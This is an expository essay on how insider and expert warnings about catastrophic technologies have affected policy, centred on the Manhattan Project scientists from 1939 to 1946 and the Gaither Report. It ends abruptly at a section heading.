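# Insider disclosures and expert warnings about catastrophic technologies, and their effect on policy

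## What counts as a warning, and how to tell whether it changed policy

Some of the people who build or study nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, mass surveillance and artificial intelligence have warned others about them. They have written to heads of state, signed petitions, resigned, given documents to journalists and campaigned in public. Governments acted on some of these warnings within months and never acted on others. The physicist Leo Szilard saw both outcomes. In 1939 he helped Albert Einstein warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues on the American bomb project petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but the petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

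A claim that a warning changed policy is a claim about what would have happened without it, so the outcomes alone do not show how much either warning mattered. Roosevelt might have started a bomb project a little later without Einstein's letter, and Truman might have gone ahead with the bombing even if he had read the petition.

### Insiders, experts, whistleblowers and leakers

An insider works, or has worked, for the organisation whose conduct or technology the warning concerns. An expert warning is a public or private statement of danger based on the speaker's knowledge of the field. It can come from an outsider, as Einstein's did in 1939, or an insider, as Szilard's did in 1945.

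Whistleblowing is a narrower idea. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defined it as present or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. On this account, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves and have to rely on someone else's power. The practice must also go beyond what members and society accept that the organisation may do, so an employee who only wants a legitimate policy changed is a dissenter but not a whistleblower.

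That last condition suits fraud better than weapons research. A government that designs a nuclear weapon usually acts within its lawful authority, even though its own scientists may expect a catastrophe. For dangerous technologies, it makes sense to widen the term "whistleblowing" to include an insider's disclosure of danger as well as of wrongdoing. However, this makes whistleblowing harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement over policy.

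Scholars also disagree about where the disclosure has to go. Some count only complaints to outsiders, and *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes one definition that requires a release of non-public information outside the normal channels. Near and Miceli include internal complaints. They argue that a report to anyone can threaten an organisation by showing that somebody knows about the practice and means to stop it.

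A leak is an unauthorised release of secret or confidential material, usually to the press. An engineer who reports a reactor fault to an inspector is a whistleblower but has not leaked anything. Leaks also happen without whistleblowing, such as when an aide secretly gives a newspaper a rival's draft budget.

### The channels, from private to public

| Channel | Whom it can reach | What the person risks |
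|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | Superiors who can fix the problem and colleagues who can check the claim | Silence from above; a mark against the author among those who control pay and promotion |
| Petition | The head of the organisation or government, with proof that many people share the worry | The employer learns every signatory's name |
| Approach to a legislator or regulator | Officials who can demand documents, hold hearings and write rules | Retaliation; prosecution, if secrets go to someone without clearance |
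| Resignation | Colleagues, and the public if the person explains the reason | Income, access to information and any influence inside |
| Leak | The press, voters and foreign governments | Dismissal, prison, and no control over how others use the material |
| Open letter | The public and politicians at the same moment | Reputation, above all if the danger fails to appear |
| Campaign | Voters and parliaments, over years | A career's worth of time, and standing as a neutral expert |

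Most insiders seem to begin with private channels. Near and Miceli cite Alan Westin's case studies of corporate whistleblowers, the great majority of whom considered themselves loyal employees. They complained inside the firm, were rebuffed and punished, and only then went outside. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* gives a small example from a Canadian hospital, where Susan Ray reported a fellow nurse's treatment of psychologically disturbed patients. When that had no effect, she complained to the professional regulator, and her colleagues criticized her.

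American activists in the 1970s argued that society has a right to know about anyone who puts it at risk, whatever the organisation would prefer. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) recounts that policymakers in some countries came to favour internal reporting during the 1990s, which was expected to correct malpractice without a scandal and protect the employee from reprisals. Whether it does so depends on how the organisation responds. Near and Miceli list five possible responses: the organisation may correct the fault and reward the employee, buy the employee's compliance, cut the employee off from colleagues and information, attack the employee's credibility, or punish the employee as an example to others.

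People say that their decision to speak up depends more on whether it would work than on fear of punishment. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees for a 1981 report, about 80 per cent of respondents put the prospect that reporting would work among their two most important motives, while about 40 per cent chose protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggest that people consider the likely punishment only once they believe that speaking up could succeed.

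### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) described two ways people can respond when they are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a country. They can leave (exit), or speak up and try to fix the problem (voice). Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and speak up. Resignation is the only form of exit in the table, and it serves as a warning only if the person also says why they left.

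In 1970 Anthony Lake and three other aides quit the staff of Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, over the invasion of Cambodia. They did not publicise their reasons, and their departure went unnoticed, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). Resignations can also weaken dissent within an organisation. Hirschman pointed out that this happens when the most valuable members leave, and if the most worried scientists resign from a weapons laboratory, the colleagues who remain are less worried.

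Peter Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, goes further and argues that military officers should never resign in protest. They can already advise their civilian superiors within the chain of command, he writes, and a country rarely gains when a general provokes a crisis to publicize a disagreement. His argument is strongest when elected leaders have heard the advice and rejected it, and weaker when they have not heard it or are deceiving the public. An official who faced such a choice wrote in the Texas National Security Review (2021) that silence might be complicity, speaking out would break a pledge of impartial service, and resigning might give the post to someone with fewer scruples.

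Hirschman noted the "extreme reluctance" of American officials to resign in protest, but that reluctance may have weakened. In *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington counted 72 federal officials who did so publicly in the months after Donald Trump's second term began. The count does not show whether any of these resignations changed policy.

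### Four levels of effect

A policy effect is a change in a government's or company's decisions that would probably not have happened, or not then, without the warning. Much that people call "impact" falls short of this, so it helps to keep four levels apart:

- Public attention: newspapers cover the danger and ordinary people have heard of it.
- Official debate: a legislature holds hearings, or ministers discuss a paper on the subject.
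- A decision: someone with authority signs an order, passes a law, or funds or cancels a programme.
- A constraint that lasts: a treaty, statute or inspection system still binds officials who took no part in the original decision and might prefer to be free of it.

Public policy researchers similarly distinguish agenda setting from adoption. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when a government chooses an idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy.

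Warnings do not have to pass through these levels in order. Einstein's private letter led to a decision without any public attention, while a campaign can hold the public's attention for a decade without producing a rule. A warning can also backfire, since a government that learns of a dangerous technology may decide to build it first.

### Policy windows and epistemic communities

Timing partly explains why a warning can get attention without leading to a decision. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that three streams of activity run through government more or less independently. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them as the problems competing for policymakers' attention, the proposals that specialists develop inside and outside government, and the political circumstances of the day. A policy window opens briefly when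 a pressing problem coincides with a ready proposal and the political will to act. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their own time and resources in a change, try to join the three streams before the window closes.

Most policy windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand. This is a problem for insiders, who usually know enough to describe a danger but not to draft a law. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarizing Kingdon, lists other reasons a window closes: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Experts who agree about a danger but not about the remedy can lose their chance for that last reason.

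Researchers have applied Kingdon's framework loosely. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited his work or later accounts of the framework, and judged that only 334 applied it. The basic requirement also varies. *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, from the Global Family Research Project, requires only two of the three elements. The reasoning can also be circular. If a historian infers that a window was open from the fact that policy changed, the window can't explain the change. The evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as an accident, an election, or a shift in opinion that anyone could have dated before the decision.

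Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, studied a slower route by which experts influence policy. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Such a group has most influence when decision-makers are uncertain, as after a crisis or a failed policy, and lack firm views. The group then explains the problem, proposes policies, and places its members on advisory and regulatory bodies, where their influence can outlast the initial uncertainty.

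A lone whistleblower lacks the apparatus of an expert community, but Haas concludes that the distribution of power between states limits even these communities. He cites John Ikenberry's study of post-war economic planning, in which experts could agree only on matters far from political conflict. Earlier research on informal alliances between officials of different countries found that these links weakened as an issue became more prominent. Publicity may therefore reduce experts' quiet influence even as it makes voters aware of the danger.

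### Four tests of cause

Haas calls the methods for showing expert influence "straightforward but painstaking". Researchers trace what the experts did and when, look for their influence on decision-makers at each point, work out which other outcomes were possible, and try rival explanations. The same approach yields four tests for a single warning.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check. The decision has to come after the warning reached someone who could make that decision, and while the warning was still current. The wrong timing rules out a claim of influence, but the right timing proves little, because warnings tend to be about dangers that governments are already watching.

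Stronger evidence comes from decision-makers' own minutes, drafts, diaries and letters that cite the warning or repeat its particular reasoning. Records from before the decision deserve more weight than later speeches and memoirs, since a leader may quote a respected scientist to justify a choice already made. The absence of a warning from the records is harder to interpret, because officials may hide a dissident's influence and secret archives can stay closed for decades.

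The historian then has to ask whether another cause explains the decision equally well. Cost, military advantage, a rival's move or a frightening accident may be enough to explain it without any warning. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, for instance, followed both the Cuban missile crisis and a campaign by scientists against radioactive fallout. When two causes fit, the fair conclusion may be that the warning changed the date or wording of a decision but not its direction.

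The last test is to compare the case with a similar one in which nobody gave the warning, or nobody heard it. Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and looking at each country before, during and after. He also notes that states have reacted differently to the same expert evidence, and cites work on how Britain and the United States assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. These differences show that evidence alone does not determine policy. For catastrophic technologies, comparison is the weakest test in practice, because there are few cases and no two are much alike.

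### Why famous cases mislead

Studying only well-known warnings creates selection bias, even if each one is judged carefully, because forgotten warnings and false alarms drop out of the record. In a hypothetical example, 100 people warn of a catastrophe, 30 of them are right, and governments act on 10 of the right warnings and 10 of the wrong ones. Historians then write about only the 10 right warnings that governments acted on and 10 more right ones that governments ignored before a disaster. Their readers will conclude that warnings are always right and that governments act on half of them. In the full set, 30 per cent of the warnings are right and governments act on 20 per cent.

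Other filters act before a warning becomes public. If people speak mainly when they expect to succeed, as the survey of federal employees suggests, then warnings that seem hopeless never enter the record. Internal memos that worked seldom enter it either, because the organisation fixed the fault and nobody had reason to go to the press. Public whistleblowers are largely people whose internal complaints failed, so we cannot use their stories to estimate how often internal complaints fail. Scholarship is selective too. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) criticises most research on expert communities for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases.

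Acting on a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. If a government intervenes and no disaster follows, the intervention may have worked, or there may never have been a danger. Only evidence about the technology itself, such as a later measurement or details of a rival's actual weapons programme, can show which explanation is correct. Whether a warning was right is therefore a separate question from whether anyone acted on it, and governments have at times acted decisively on false warnings.

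## The atomic scientists, 1939–1946

Between 1939 and 1946, the scientists behind the first atomic bombs raised concerns through a private letter, a resignation, an internal report, a petition and finally a public campaign. Most of them worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme with laboratories in Chicago, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Their warnings are easier to compare than most because many of the same people were addressing the same government about the same technology.

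### The Einstein–Szilard letter

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus just before Christmas 1938. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and now feared that German physicists would build a bomb. He had no access to the White House, so he and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939.

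The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939) was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction soon, but that powerful new bombs were only "conceivable—though much less certain". He thought a bomb carried by ship might destroy a port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. His evidence about Germany was limited. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, look for uranium ore and help university laboratories find money, partly from private donors, but he did not ask for a bomb programme.

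Alexander Sachs, an economist who informally advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October, delayed by the outbreak of war. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funds until Sachs returned for breakfast the next morning. On 19 October the president wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee on uranium. It met two days later (National Geographic, 2017), and by November it had recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020). The first grant, about $6,000, went to the chain-reaction work of Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University.

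### What Britain's MAUD report added

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, gave a similar warning in 1940, supported by calculations for a bomb. They too feared that German scientists had the same idea. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* traces how their paper led to an expert committee, codenamed MAUD. The two men could not be members because they were refugees, so they served as consultants.

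In July 1941, a draft of Britain's MAUD report reached Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research in the United States. The British scientists estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush had just read a disappointing American study. The US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the British report with turning the American effort around, because the British report contained an actual plan from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted.

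Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Roosevelt told him to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. An American committee then confirmed the main British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned its report with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

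Under the four tests of cause, there is a strong case that Einstein's letter led to the committee of 1939. Roosevelt created it within eight days of hearing Sachs and told Einstein so in writing, and it is hard to find another explanation that fits as well. The case that the letter led to the decision of October 1941 is much weaker, because two years had passed and the record of the meeting is about British findings. The committee was even an obstacle. *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, recounts that a visiting British physicist, Marcus Oliphant, discovered in August 1941 that the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, had never shown the MAUD report to its members.

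Britain's government had no letter from Einstein, yet by the summer of 1941 its scientists had reached a firmer conclusion about the bomb than Washington's. The Nuclear Museum in New Mexico nevertheless calls Einstein's letter "vital", because the early committee that followed it led to the organisation that developed the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, cautions that nobody can change one variable in the past and know what would have followed. The letter probably gave American research an earlier start, while Britain's MAUD report and then Pearl Harbor turned that research into a weapons programme.

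Einstein was right about the physics, apart from the bomb's weight. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but the threat was much smaller than he supposed. Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Einstein later said that if he had known they would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). The letter has since become a cautionary tale about imagined races, above all in Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

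### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day in the fight against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West.

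Rotblat asked to go home towards the end of 1944, when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier that accused him of being a spy who planned to return to Britain, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though he says the visits had nothing to do with the project and that his superior, James Chadwick, had approved them. He could show that agents had invented some of the conversations in the dossier, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

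The chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train between Washington and New York before he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

His departure was therefore exit without voice, in Hirschman's terms. His colleagues had not heard his argument, so they could not respond to it, and his leaving had no visible effect on policy. The story of the dossier depends on Rotblat's own memory four decades later, so it's hard to know how far the authorities would have gone to keep him.

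Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once a German bomb was no longer likely. Rotblat asked others why they stayed. The most common reason was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide.

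Ignorance may also partly explain why scientists stayed. Scientists in Chicago wrote in June 1945 that they had worried about a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, so Rotblat's information had evidently not reached everyone. But scientists did not rush to leave after Germany surrendered in May, which supports his view that they had acquired other motives for the work. Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

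### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, the group of senior officials who handled atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the news reached the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago site, seven scientists, including Szilard, formed a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. They finished their report on 11 June.

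Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on atomic bombs. Foreign scientists already understood the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was so large that it would almost certainly find uranium on its own territory. American industry could build more and better bombs than a rival, but a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack by an enemy who hid bombs in American cities. Without an international agreement, they saw no protection except scattering the country's industry and urban population.

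The Franck Report argued that other governments would want an agreement on nuclear weapons, since every country had cities to lose, and that the main obstacle was mistrust. A surprise attack on Japan would make the mistrust worse, because it would be hard to believe a country that had developed such a weapon in secret, used it without notice and then proposed to ban it. The report suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then rejected an ultimatum, the United States could still use the bomb, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved.

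This case for a demonstration depended on international control being achievable. The committee expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the world learned that the bomb existed, and a demonstration would reveal the bomb as surely as an attack would. If control was hopeless, it wrote, the United States should probably avoid even a demonstration and use the delay to increase its lead.

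The Franck Report forecast the arms race well. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union, which the committee had not foreseen. The report underestimated the weapon. It said that in ten years a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, but the Nagasaki bomb had about that force two months later. The report also said a race would probably lead to nuclear war, which has not happened. It is doubtful that a demonstration of the bomb would have prevented the race, because the Soviet programme was already growing before the war ended.

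Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), and Franck had to leave it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also objected that if the bomb were not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in another. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report.

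Four leading physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton, considered a demonstration of the bomb as scientific advisers to the Interim Committee. They could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and on 21 June the committee reaffirmed its decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that neither group seriously considered the Franck Report's proposals for international control, on which its whole argument rested. Officials later blotted out parts of the report with ink. Eugene Rabinowitch, its main drafter, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists.

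### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. It is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. Its 70 signatories, including Szilard, ranged from research assistants to the future Nobel laureate Wigner.

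Howard Gest, a chemist who had signed at Oak Ridge, searched the National Archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 150 signers in all, including 67 on an Oak Ridge version that asked for a demonstration and 18 on another petition. He found 67 names on the Chicago text rather than 70, and published counts still differ. No signatures came from Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating the petition there.

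Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the papers to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Nichols sent them to Groves on 25 July, and Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August. Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson explained why in a memorandum of May 1946: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the advisory panel, and the president was out of the country. But the panel was a poor substitute for the petition, because its four members had rejected the view most petitioners held.

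At Compton's request, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, also polled 150 of its scientists in mid-July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these answers:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
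| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the top two rows and wrote in his memoirs that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding the second and third rows instead gives 72 per cent who wanted some demonstration and another offer of surrender before full use. Both sums are correct, but Daniels did not define "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. The poll does show that few of these scientists would have ruled out military use altogether, and that few wanted it without a demonstration first.

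The petition might not have changed Truman's decision even if he had read it. The order to drop the bombs went out on 25 July, the date of Nichols's covering letter to Groves. The next day the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which Japan's government did not accept. Truman could have argued that this met Szilard's main condition, although the declaration mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had much better access than the petitioners, but he also failed when he opposed using the bomb without warning. According to the historian Alice Kimball Smith, quoted by Gest, Bard resigned on 1 July, obtained an interview with Truman and told him that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman replied that he had considered the matter carefully.

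In an interview with Will Thomas, Wellerstein argues that Truman never received a detailed briefing on how the military would use the bomb. If so, a plain statement about cities might have told him something new. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. The petition probably came too late to change the first attack, but this was never tested because officials filed it away.

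Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilard since at least 4 July 1945, when he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about him (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). The archives also contain two later lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and note when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, but the lists alone do not prove it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret, and it remained so until 1958.

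### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

Hiroshima ended the secrecy about the bomb's existence, so the scientists could finally address the public. Members of the Franck group helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago, and in October 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn people about nuclear weapons. Scientists' associations at the main project sites formed a national body, soon known as the Federation of American Scientists.

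They already had a bill to oppose, which War Department lawyers had drafted and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson had introduced on 3 October 1945. It would have given atomic energy to a part-time commission, allowed serving officers to hold the top posts and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held a single day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, partly because they wanted a law quickly.

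Many younger scientists thought the May-Johnson bill would keep research under the army and make ordinary scientific conversation dangerous. They went to Washington, explained nuclear physics to members of Congress and wrote to newspapers. Representative May had to reopen his hearings for another day, and Szilard testified. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill. President Truman's administration had first backed the May-Johnson bill, but Truman endorsed civilian control early in 1946 and signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

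The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians, which took over the project from the army in January 1947. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed Congress while it was considering the bill, and the final Act created a military liaison committee and put a serving officer in charge of the weapons division. It also made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and set a maximum penalty of death for disclosing it with intent to harm the country.

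The evidence that this campaign affected policy is stronger than for any of the scientists' wartime protests. The May–Johnson bill had the War Department's support and seemed likely to pass quickly, the scientists objected before it stalled, and the Act met their main objection. Other opposition also contributed. White House officials disliked a commission that the president could not easily control, and senators resented the attempt to rush the bill through a military committee. These disputes might have produced amendments without the campaign, but a wholly civilian commission seems much less likely. A few months earlier, Groves and Stimson's staff had been able to block the same scientists' papers, but in the autumn the scientists could reach an audience outside military control, including a senator who needed a bill.

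Civilian control settled who would make the bombs. It did little to limit how many, and the commission had built roughly 300 by 1950.

### International control, the hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

The scientists' larger aim was the agreement that Franck's committee had called for. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Any national plant of this kind would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess whether it was peaceful. The proposal partly resembled the ore controls that the Franck Report had suggested.

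Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and would not give up its veto. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so it had no prospect of adoption. Acheson and Lilienthal's version might have been easier to accept, but Stalin was already building a bomb and had little reason to freeze an American monopoly. The scientists who had persuaded the American government to propose international control had no way to persuade the Soviet government.

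The Act of 1946 did give the scientists an official channel, a General Advisory Committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the committee had to advise on a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no obvious upper limit on its power. In October the eight members present unanimously advised against the programme. Six wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

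Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. By Lilienthal's account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said yes he saw no alternative. The committee was right that the 1949 design was unpromising, and the weapon became practical only after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach in 1951. Its hope of Soviet restraint was probably mistaken, since Soviet physicists had begun work on hydrogen weapons before Truman's decision. The committee's members had secret information, legal standing and direct access to the government, all of which the petitioners of 1945 had lacked. Fear of a rival still outweighed their advice, and Szilard had used the same fear to get Roosevelt's attention in 1939.

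In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had earlier handled Szilard's petition, sent the letter of charges. The letter listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb alongside his prewar communist associations. A three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954 and found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired.

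The commissioners in the majority said they were judging Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his advice, and he had admitted lying to security officers during the war. But the government had known about most of this when it cleared him in 1947, and the changes since then were mainly his position on the hydrogen bomb and the enemies it had made him. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying the process had been flawed.

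## The missile gap, Team B and Curveball: warnings that were wrong

The atomic scientists who feared a German bomb in 1939 overestimated how close Germany was to building one. American experts and officials later made similar errors, in some cases with far more secret intelligence. In the late 1950s they warned that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States, and in 1976 they warned that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. In 2003 the US secretary of state told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. People in power took all of these warnings seriously, but much of the information in them was false.

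### The Gaither Report

In the spring of 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration asked a panel of scientists, businessmen and former officials to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the Ford Foundation, led the panel until he fell ill. The *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian describes a group of more than ninety people, some of whom saw especially sensitive intelligence. While the panel worked, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

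The panel reported on 7 November 1957. Its full text appears in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs and might be able to attack with them by 1959. American nuclear strength then rested on Strategic Air Command's bombers, which needed time to take off, and the country had no radar that could warn of a missile attack. The panel wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. It estimated that its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and air defences another $25 billion, at a time when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year.

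The panel admitted it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to gather more intelligence, even at some risk. It expressed much less doubt about what to do, and told Eisenhower that failing to act at once would expose the country to an unacceptable risk.

Eisenhower was not convinced. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he said the country should neither panic nor become complacent, and asked how much of the national income Americans would agree to spend. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, objected that if the United States built shelters its European allies could not afford, it could write those allies off. Eisenhower remarked that it would be interesting to see how long the morning's business stayed secret.

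The report stayed secret for about six weeks. Several panel members had wanted to publish it "to alert the people", according to the National Guardian (1958), a left-wing American weekly, but Eisenhower overruled them. The Washington Post printed a summary on 20 December and the New York Herald Tribune another two days later. The Press (1957) of New Zealand quoted Eisenhower's press secretary as replying that some of the published claims were "completely contrary to the report". Eisenhower refused to give the report to a Senate subcommittee, which The Harvard Crimson called "an act of political cowardice". The public could not check the claims against the text until The New York Times won an appeal for its release in January 1973.

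Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, compared the report the senators had not seen with his own recent testimony to them and found that, with a few exceptions, it contained no significant statement about Soviet capabilities that he had not already given them (*Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, 1957). The panel had largely taken its view of the Soviet Union from the intelligence agencies, so its report did not independently confirm the agencies' view.

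### Forecasts of hundreds of missiles

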